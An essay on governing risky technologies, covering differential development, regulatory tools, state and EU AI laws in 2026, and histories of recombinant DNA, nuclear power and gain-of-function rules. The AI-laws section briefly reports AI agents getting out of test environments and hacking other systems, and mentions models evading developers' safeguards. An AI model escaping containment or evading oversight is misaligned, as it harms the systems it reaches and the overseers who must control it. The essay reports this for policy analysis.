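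Suppose that in 10 years scientists will learn how to make a deadly new virus, and in 15 they will develop a vaccine that works against it. If the risk of an attack or accident that starts a pandemic is 1% a year until the vaccine arrives, the total risk over those five years is 4.9%. If funding brought the vaccine forward by four years and restrictions delayed the virus by two, both would still be developed, but the vaccine would arrive a year before the virus. The order matters because, as Bostrom has conjectured, people may eventually develop every important capability that is possible unless research stops altogether.

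Defensive technologies include vaccines and sensors that detect new pathogens early. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg also describes ways to make the dangerous technology itself safer, such as better screening of the genes that customers order from DNA-synthesis companies. Sometimes a safer technology can replace the dangerous one. For example, some researchers have proposed vaccinating wild animals with a virus that spreads between them, and Sandberg suggests that a method without a virus might do the same at less risk.

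Speeding up defenses is also easier to coordinate than stopping a dangerous project. If ten laboratories could each run a reckless experiment, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead. But if ten funders each have a 30% chance of seeing the value of a vaccine, there is a 97% chance that at least one pays for it.

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the blockchain Ethereum, popularized a version of this idea in a 2023 essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto. Buterin calls his position d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralized and democratic. He wants to speed up technologies that are more useful for defense than for harm and that do not put power in the hands of a small elite. Sandbrink and colleagues would count a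 worldwide system for detecting pathogens as protective, but it might fail Buterin's test if one government controlled it. A year later, Buterin (2025) pointed to progress on open-source vaccines and growing interest in indoor air quality. Cleaner air is an especially good example of a defensive technology, because it protects against airborne germs that nobody has identified yet and is hard to turn into a weapon.

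### Von Neumann's objection

All of this assumes that somebody can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. In *Can we survive technology?*, the essay that Clancy quotes, von Neumann (1955) argued that nobody could keep them apart for long. He expected people to learn to control the climate, for example, and thought the knowledge needed to prevent hurricanes would also be useful for climatic warfare. Governments that tried to separate secret military science from open science succeeded for perhaps five years at a time.

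Von Neumann added that a ban would have to be permanent and worldwide, since any country that broke it could gain a military advantage. An authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems. He also thought industrial civilization would not accept a ban until the disasters it feared had happened.

Some cases suggest that it is hard to predict how a technology will be used. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to develop stealth bombers. But Sandberg, who tells this story, thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from what defines a technology. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than ordinary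 weapons, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. The risk is just as plain in an experiment meant to make a dangerous virus spread more easily.

Countries have also sometimes restricted a use without giving up the science behind it. A 1977 treaty prohibits severe or widespread modification of the weather for military purposes, which is close to von Neumann's example. Sandberg notes that militarily useful weather control still does not exist. That may have little to do with the treaty, since the technology never worked well.

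Clancy replies that even a few years of separation can be valuable. This fits the example of the virus and the vaccine, where keeping the dangerous method out of reach for five years would be enough. Von Neumann's objection is stronger for a general-purpose technology such as AI than for a single kind of experiment, and Sandberg accepts that differential development is less likely to work for such technologies.

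Von Neumann concludes, in a passage reprinted in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, that the only remaining safeguard is a long sequence of "small, correct decisions". This is closer to regulated development than to a ban or complete freedom.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The historian of science David Collingridge argued that governments could easily control a technology while it is new, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology and resist any change. Gans gives the example of nuclear reactors. The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, and companies then developed the same design for power stations, although heavy-water reactors were probably safer. By the time safety became a public concern, the alternatives were far less developed.

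*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares several decades of cases and finds that Collingridge's dilemma is real but often less severe than he feared. A new machine may do harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a pollutant scientists already understand. In civil aviation and nuclear power, severe accidents are too rare for engineers to learn much from them, but a fairly small number of expert organizations run the equipment and can build in several layers of protection. Control is also strong when the danger comes from research, because public agencies fund much of the work and the scientists involved mostly know one another. In the 1970s, biologists paused the first experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, assessed the danger, and resumed under tighter safety rules. According to the article, this may have been good management or just good luck.

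The dilemma is hardest to escape when a substance harms people or the environment in an unsuspected way. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators, seemed harmless until chemists discovered in the 1970s that they destroy the ozone layer. The dilemma is also severe when the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, or when one name covers many different activities, as "artificial intelligence" and "synthetic biology" do. But governments that wait for proof of harm can sometimes still control a technology. The original working paper of *Differential technology development* (2022) argues that protective technologies can still help after a harmful one has spread widely. Governments also eventually replaced most chlorofluorocarbons.

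Limiting how fast a technology grows helps keep it small enough to control while people learn about it. But the limit has to be in place early, when its supporters have the least evidence to justify it. And if the harm appears only at full scale, even a long period of slow growth may give no warning.

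## What does regulated development consist of?

Limiting how fast a technology grows is only one tool of regulated development. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, studied how the United States had handled five dangers, among them toxic chemicals, nuclear power and early genetic engineering, and asked why none had led to a catastrophe there. They found regulators using most of the parts of a sensible system, though seldom all at once. They had expected to find that the government had handled these dangers badly.

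People usually solve complicated problems by trial and error. This works if mistakes are mild and become apparent quickly, but mistakes with a dangerous technology may be severe and slow to appear. Under Morone and Woodhouse's approach, regulators first make mistakes survivable by protecting against the worst outcome and erring on the side of caution while they know little. They then test the technology and learn from experience, addressing the most important questions first. As they learn more, they tighten or loosen the original precautions.

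The good record is weaker evidence for this system than it looks. A country with a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe would have a 74% chance of avoiding one for thirty years. Morone and Woodhouse also studied dangers that might kill thousands of people a year, not billions. But their scheme makes clear what each tool is for, and the tools would apply to a new project in roughly the following order.

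### Risk assessment

Before anyone builds a reactor, engineers try to list every sequence of failures that could damage its core, which holds the fuel. Core accidents are too rare for their rate to be measured reliably, but pumps and pipes fail often enough in industry to have known failure rates. The engineers multiply the rates along each sequence and add the results to estimate how often the core would be damaged.

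Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and each of two emergency pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the core loses its cooling once in 10 million reactor-years. But if a flood or a wiring fault disables both pumps in one of every 1,000 pipe breaks, the core loses its cooling about once in a million reactor-years.

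An assessment helps engineers decide which dangers to fix. It fails when they overlook a possible sequence of events or wrongly assume that two failures are independent. According to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), assessments showed how dangerous it would be for a nuclear plant to lose all its alternating current, so in 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to be able to withstand this for a set time. Morone and Woodhouse think such assessments are good at finding weak points in a design but cannot establish how safe a reactor is overall. An assessment of a mirror microbe would reveal even less, because nobody has failure rates for the steps by which one might spread.

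### Numerical limits

Once assessors have estimated a probability, regulators have to decide whether it is low enough. In 1986 the NRC set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbor's ordinary risk of accidental death. About 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year at the time, so the goal limits the added risk to each neighbor to 1 in 2 million per year. Nobody can observe a risk that small, so the NRC also has a simpler goal of no more than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. It treats these goals as general guidance, not as requirements for licensing a particular plant.

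About 440 reactors operate worldwide. If each exactly met the core-damage goal of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, there would be 0.044 accidents a year, or one every 23 years. At that rate, there would have been 1.5 accidents over the 15,400 reactor-years accumulated worldwide by about 2012.

The table compares the goal with what happened, using counts that Siu and colleagues collected. The last column gives the chance of at least that many accidents if every reactor exactly met the goal and accidents were independent.

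| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Rate | Chance if reactors met the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadest count, including early and experimental reactors | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 | Under 1 in a million |
| Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima | 6 | 15,400 | 1 in 2,600 | 0.5% |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 4 | 15,400 | 1 in 3,900 | 7% |
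| US light-water reactors only (Three Mile Island) | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,800 | 32% |

The world's reactors have probably done worse than the goal, perhaps by a factor of three or four. The strength of the evidence depends on how the Fukushima meltdowns are counted. One tsunami caused three reactors to melt down there in 2011, so the meltdowns were not independent, and the 7% figure is fairer than the 0.5%. The American record alone provides very little evidence.

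Siu and colleagues object that worldwide averages lump together very different reactors and leave out the improvements that engineers made after each accident. Recent assessments of American plants range from one core-damage accident in 250,000 reactor-years to one in 10,000, with a median of one in 20,000. At the median rate, a fleet of 95 reactors would have an accident about every 210 years, which is too rare to test the assessments against experience any time soon.

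A risk limit that suits local accidents is far too loose for global ones. Suppose 440 laboratories each run an experiment that could kill everyone, and each keeps to the NRC's limit of 1 in 2 million a year for any one person. Because all the laboratories endanger the same 8 billion people, their risks add up to about 1 in 4,500 a year, or a 2% chance of human extinction each century. The risks from 440 reactors do not add up this way, because each reactor mainly endangers its own neighbors. If the laboratories had to meet only the core-damage goal of 1 in 10,000 a year, extinction would come after about 23 years on average. To keep the total risk to one in a million a year, a regulator would have to hold each laboratory to 1 in 440 million.

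A limit of zero fails for a different reason. The Delaney Clause, an American law, prohibited adding any amount of a cancer-causing substance to food. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, they could find something objectionable in almost every food, and regulators rarely applied the clause.

### Containment

Containment limits the damage a mistake can do. It is especially useful because nobody has to foresee the mistake. A strong building around a reactor can hold in radioactive material whether a pump failed or an operator pressed the wrong button. Biologists can similarly work in sealed laboratories and use microbes too weak to survive outside them.

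Containment may stop working as a technology grows. By the late 1960s, American reactors were so large that engineers could no longer guarantee the containment building would hold after a meltdown, so regulators concentrated on preventing meltdowns. Containment was never an option for gases that spread through the whole atmosphere.

When containment is impossible, Morone and Woodhouse suggest looking for other ways to keep a mistake from becoming a disaster. A government can limit the size or number of reactors, or require backup cooling so that a leak does not become a meltdown. It can also reduce the harm afterward, for example by giving people potassium iodide pills to protect them from thyroid cancer. Measures taken afterward help least in a global catastrophe, because they usually rely on help from an undamaged region.

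### Staged tests and stopping rules

Staged tests limit how far a project can go before people know how the technology behaves. A stopping rule specifies the results that would end the project or hold it at its present stage. The developer should write the rule down beforehand, because a team that has spent years on a project will be tempted to accept almost any result.

*Technology Governance* discusses recommendations of this kind for gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population. Researchers would move to the next phase only if they met criteria set in advance for that study. But the recommendations do not include goals for the drive itself, such as how stable it must remain as the population evolves. A team that set weak criteria could therefore follow the whole procedure and still release something dangerous.

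Testing also has practical limits. In 1985, engineers in Idaho let a small reactor lose its coolant to learn what radioactive material would escape from the fuel. Melting a full-sized reactor would have been far riskier, and would have shown only one of the many courses a meltdown can take. There can also be too many things to test. When Morone and Woodhouse wrote, American companies were using more than 60,000 chemicals, and scientists had adequately tested only about 2,000 of them to see whether they cause cancer.

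### Licenses and incident reports

A license controls who may go ahead and on what conditions. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can't start until the regulator is satisfied. Licensing doesn't control developers who never apply. It can also fail by demanding too little, or by demanding so much that money goes to the wrong precautions. Morone and Woodhouse reproduce estimates that highway safety programs cost about $140,000 for each life saved, while one device for removing hydrogen from reactors cost $3 billion per life. They also thought the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had so many rules that the important ones got lost.

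Incident reports let a regulator learn from near misses, which are much more common than disasters. When a reactor operator reports a serious fault, the NRC can calculate how likely it was to lead to core damage. The NRC would generally send a larger inspection team for a fault with a 1-in-1,000 chance of core damage than for one with a 1-in-a-million chance.

This system fails if operators hide their mistakes, or if nobody notices the important report among the thousands that the NRC received each year. Some harms take a long time to appear. Persuasive evidence of the damage done by the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate. Some catastrophes might also happen without any near misses beforehand.

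### Liability and insurance

A developer who has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, including those the regulator has not thought of. But that reason weakens when the damage could exceed the developer's wealth. Suppose an operator worth $10 billion runs a reactor with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of doing $90 billion of damage, about as much as the Fukushima disaster. The expected damage is $9 million a year, but the operator's expected loss is only $1 million because it can't lose more than it has. It would therefore refuse to spend $5 million a year to remove the danger.

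The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires US reactor owners to insure themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site must carry $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor. The insurance and the owners' contributions together provide about $16.3 billion.

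The Act makes it much more likely that victims get paid. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families returned what they did not spend, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has used up the first layer of insurance.

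But the Act also caps what the industry has to pay. If an accident at one reactor did $90 billion of damage, about $74 billion would be above the cap, and Congress would decide whether to cover it. If three reactors failed together, as at Fukushima, the cap would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy, since owners do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. Supporters answer that under ordinary law, victims might wait longer for their money or never get it. The shared layer has a mixed effect on safety. It gives owners a reason to watch one another, but the owner responsible for the accident contributes no more to that layer than the others do.

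Neither the Price-Anderson Act nor insurance can provide compensation after an accident that leaves nobody to sue, pay or collect. A government could instead charge the developer for the risk in advance. It would need a good estimate of the accident's probability, since an estimate ten times too low would make the charge ten times too small.

### Conditional moratoria

A conditional moratorium provides more time when no other tool is ready. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Its rival Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*.

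A moratorium can fail because its conditions are vague or because it stops the research needed to end it. If biologists halted all work on a suspect microbe, they could never find out whether it was safe, so a good moratorium exempts safety tests. A voluntary pause is also hard to sustain, because a company that pauses falls behind any rival that continues.

### AI laws in December 2026

American states have mostly adopted risk assessments and incident reports for AI, and have largely let companies decide what their safety plans contain. The laws cover "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced ones, and place their heaviest duties on large developers.

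California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework that includes its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its precautions, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Every three months it must also send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, since a model can do harm before its release.

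Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what counts as an incident, including a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. But an analysis for the California Assembly pointed out that an earlier version of the bill did not set any particular standards for the companies' plans, and the final law doesn't either.

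New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with power to make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will have to follow the frameworks they publish, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They must also file a statement of who they are and who owns them before they develop or deploy a frontier model in the state, and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Developers do not need the state's approval for the model, so this is closer to registering a car than to licensing a reactor.

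Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect in January 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year, the first such requirement in the country. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer.

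The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that these audits check whether a company has followed its own standards. An auditor could therefore report that a company had followed a weak plan perfectly. The other two states, New York and California, do not require even these audits. New York removed a similar requirement after negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, and an early version of California's bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required audits from 2030.

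Liability plays a small part in these laws. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company subject to the audit requirement, which applies above $500 million in yearly revenue, the first fine would be less than 0.2% of that revenue. Illinois and New York also bar private lawsuits under their acts, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. None of the three states requires developers to insure against a catastrophe.

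The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). Blocking a model from the market has some of the same effect as revoking a license.

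These powers may not cover accidents during development. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and Reuters relayed a report in early December 2026 that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies. But some lawyers argue that the law doesn't apply to such testing because of an exemption for research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

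None of these laws sets a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe, whereas the NRC's goals set one for reactor accidents. The laws also let a company train a more capable model without first getting a regulator's permission.

### Agreed limits on capability

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman reasoned that people might lose control of a system far beyond their understanding, even if it shared their goals (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). At the first threshold, the main question would be whether developers can reliably monitor what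 a model does.

This is a staged test with a stopping rule, but the proposal does not specify who would enforce it or what governments would do. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that raises this probability to 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5. Because lower scores are better, the threshold would be a score that developers could not go below without showing their safeguards.

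According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. He had called for shared measures of progress a week earlier. OpenAI has published its own scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

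Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. For example, a company might make a model excellent at writing software while leaving it poor at predicting the test text. Kaplan also thinks the limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks and can make it much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

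Morone and Woodhouse mention a similar precaution for nuclear power, limiting the size of reactors. An inspector can measure a reactor's output in megawatts, and a larger core contains more radioactive material. AI capability has no agreed unit yet, and it is less directly related to danger, since a very capable model that people can monitor may be safer than a weaker one they cannot.

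## What happened when risky technologies were regulated?

The American laws on AI are too recent to judge by their results. Governments have regulated genetic engineering, nuclear power and research on dangerous germs for much longer, so economists and historians can now measure some of the costs, though they have a harder time saying which disasters the rules prevented.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They usually copied this *recombinant DNA* by putting it into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Some worried that bacteria carrying, for example, genes from a tumor virus might escape from a laboratory, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer. They had no evidence that this would happen and almost no data to rule it out.

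In April 1974 a committee of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University decided to ask colleagues worldwide to postpone the most dangerous experiments. As *Asilomar Conference* recounts, the committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to have guidelines written, and it called for a conference. The journal *Science* published the request that July. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

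About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, with lawyers and 16 journalists attending. A majority wanted recombinant DNA research to resume under strict guidelines. They tied the precautions to the estimated danger, so that riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They wanted a few experiments postponed indefinitely. Waiting meant giving up fairly little at that stage, because the benefits still lay in the future. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) acknowledged that nobody had yet put the techniques to practical use, but predicted that people would.

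In June 1976, NIH turned the Asilomar plan into binding guidelines for the researchers it funded. Over the next few years, scientists gathered evidence that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* does badly in the human gut. In one test, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH loosened the guidelines in 1978 and several times afterward, until most routine experiments no longer needed advance approval.

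Nobody has traced an outbreak to this routine work. Either effective guidelines or an absence of danger could explain that record, but the years after 1978 help to separate the two. If strict containment had been preventing serious harm, some harm should have appeared once ordinary laboratories were running millions of these experiments with few precautions. The danger from routine experiments was therefore probably very small from the start. However, laboratories still take the precaution of mostly using strains that do poorly in the wild, which may explain part of the record.

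The pause could have been a good decision even if there was no danger, because it gave scientists time to check and lasted only seven months. By 1982 Americans could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria. The critics had a case too. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 request, and public alarm led the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, to halt the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months.

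NIH's 1976 guidelines remained in force after the fear that produced them had faded. They regulated a method, because nobody knew at the time which uses of it were dangerous. They apply only to recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, according to a comparison published by NIH (2026), so they don't cover natural germs, however deadly. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy based on how dangerous the research is, which would also cover natural disease-causing germs and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

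### Nuclear power's safety and its price

People feared meltdowns at nuclear power plants. Governments required the plants to have licenses and, in most countries, strong containment buildings, and they tightened the rules after each serious accident.

Nuclear power has caused about as few deaths per unit of electricity as wind and solar. *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (Hannah Ritchie, Our World in Data, 2020) counts deaths from both accidents and air pollution.

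| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes about 2,300 deaths from the 2011 Fukushima accident, nearly all from the stress of evacuation, and only about 400 from Chernobyl. The Chernobyl toll is disputed. The World Health Organization has projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed, and some critics of nuclear power put the total for Europe as high as 60,000. Reactors had produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours by 2021, so even 60,000 deaths would raise the rate only to about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, a fortieth of the rate for coal.

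Two accidents give some evidence of how much of this safety came from regulation. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half of the core melted, but the containment building held in nearly all of the radioactive material. The Chernobyl reactor had no such building when it exploded in 1986. It also had a different basic design that was unstable at low power, so the containment building does not explain all of the difference between the two outcomes.

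American reactors also became much more expensive. The two newest, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, went into service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion. The evidence is mixed on whether safety rules are to blame, as critics of regulation such as Crawford argue. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987. It attributes the higher cost of containment buildings only partly to safety rules. Regulation may still have caused some of the soft costs indirectly, since a builder who has to change a design halfway through construction needs more engineers and supervisors.

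*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries and found that costs rose much less steeply outside the United States, and fell in South Korea. South Korea also regulates its reactors, so safety rules do not have to make nuclear power unaffordable. Unlike American utilities, it built the same few designs repeatedly.

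### Deaths from closing reactors

After Fukushima, Germany decided to give up nuclear power. It shut almost half of its reactors at once and the last three in 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used hourly records from power plants to train a machine-learning model that predicts how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They took the difference between this prediction and what the plants actually produced as the effect of the closures. They then estimated how much extra air pollution people breathed and how many died from it.

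Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the nuclear power Germany lost in its phase-out. The 2019 version of *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). That implies a value of nearly $8 million per death, a little below the $10 million the US government uses. The version published in 2022 lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

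Closing reactors also reduces the chance of an accident. Germany had closed ten by the end of 2017. If each would have melted down once in 3,900 years on average, roughly the world's historical rate, the ten together would have had an accident about every 390 years. To outweigh 1,100 extra deaths a year, such an accident would have to kill about 430,000 people, seven times the highest figure above for Chernobyl. If the true number of extra deaths were only a quarter as large, the accident would still have to kill more than 100,000.

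Supporters of the phase-out argue that it pushed Germany to build wind and solar power faster. If they are right, the estimate is too high, because the model predicts how existing plants would have run and is poorly suited to counting plants built only because of the phase-out. Supporters also point to nuclear waste, but Jarvis and his coauthors wrote in 2019 that even the largest estimates of the savings on waste and accidents were far less than $12 billion a year.

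Japan's shutdown killed people in a different way, by making it more expensive to heat their homes. After the accident, Japan took its reactors out of service and required them to meet new safety standards before restarting. Utilities burned imported fuel instead, and electricity prices rose, most steeply in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, used these regional differences to estimate how higher prices affected electricity use, and then how using less heating affected deaths in cold weather. They estimated that higher prices caused about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, home to 28% of the population. If the rest of the country responded the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

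The 2019 abstract compared these deaths with those from the accident itself and concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), omits the comparison. With the later count of 2,300 evacuation deaths, the claim holds only if the city estimate is extended to the whole country. The comparison is also the wrong one for judging the shutdown, which could prevent another accident but not the deaths from the one that had already happened.

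At the historical rate, Japan's roughly 50 reactors would have had about a 4.5% chance of a meltdown over three and a half years. If a meltdown were as deadly as Fukushima, that would mean about 100 expected deaths. The shutdown could therefore be expected to save more lives than it took only if Japanese reactors were at least a dozen times as dangerous as the average, or if the next accident would have been far worse than Fukushima. In March 2011 neither possibility was absurd, since a tsunami had just wrecked a plant whose owner had thought its sea wall was high enough. Both became harder to believe as inspections went on, yet the first reactor did not restart under the new standards until August 2015.

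Neither closure is a good guide to limits on technologies that could end civilization. A reactor accident can ruin a region but can't wipe out humanity, so it is an ordinary danger that governments can weigh against air pollution. The two closures do show that halting a technology can kill people when they switch to something more dangerous or go without something they need.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

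Some virologists alter viruses to learn which changes would make them more dangerous to people. This work is usually called gain-of-function research, though the term also covers many harmless experiments. The virologists hope to recognize a threatening strain in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an accident or a theft could start a pandemic, or that someone could copy a published method.

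The modern dispute began in 2011, when two teams made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. In October 2014, after government laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the White House stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause halted 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them resume.

The US pause in funding for some gain-of-function research ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted rules for reviewing proposals individually. Klotz and Koblentz, two experts on biological weapons, thought the principles reasonable but wanted a stronger review process. One weakness was that funding officials had to recognize a proposal as dangerous before reviewers saw it. The review committee considered only three projects in its first few years.

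The Covid-19 pandemic led to a much broader set of rules. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes them partly to concern about American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan, China. Research institutions spent a year preparing to comply. On May 5, 2025, the day before the rules were due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace them within 120 days and to end federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

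The White House missed that deadline by more than ten months. Meanwhile, NIH suspended about 40 experiments. In September 2025, Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts and wanted tighter rules, told Reason (2025) that he knew of no practical reason for the delay.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, prohibits federal funding for research that is likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as by helping it spread or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. Projects that might fall under this ban need a recommendation from a single independent board before they can receive funding. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work is covered, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. A scientist who discovers that a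 project has become prohibited research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that violates the policy can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The policy's most important detail for low-probability catastrophes is its definition of a potential outcome. An outcome counts only if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Suppose a project had a 1-in-10,000 chance of starting a pandemic that killed 8 million people. The expected toll would be 800 deaths, but experts might well call the outcome highly unlikely and let the project through. Meanwhile, a surge of patients that strains hospitals is severe enough to count. So the policy may be stricter about likely, moderate harms than about unlikely, extreme ones.

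Supporters of regulation are divided over the wording of the new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls, said the policy could be anything from too permissive to too restrictive (Reardon 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology warned in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that shutting down whole categories of work would weaken the response to future outbreaks. It would rather see money go to safer laboratories and training.

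The ban also has a large gap, because it covers only federally funded research. A university with federal life sciences grants must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but the policy does not forbid it. A company that takes no federal money does not have to report it. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the policy calls for further legislation to stop such research nationwide.

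The flagged projects had already been on hold for about a year when the policy came out. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), they stay on hold until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review board. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) gives deadlines of 90 days for the board, which fell in October, and 120 days for the guidance, which fell in November. The end of this conditional moratorium depends on government action, so researchers can't shorten it even if their projects are safe.

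Nobody knows whether any of these rules has prevented a pandemic. It is unclear even which way the evidence points, because scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident. If it did, oversight failed and millions of people died. If the virus came from an animal, research on which viruses threaten people might have been more useful than its critics allow, though it gave the world little warning.

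### Mirror life

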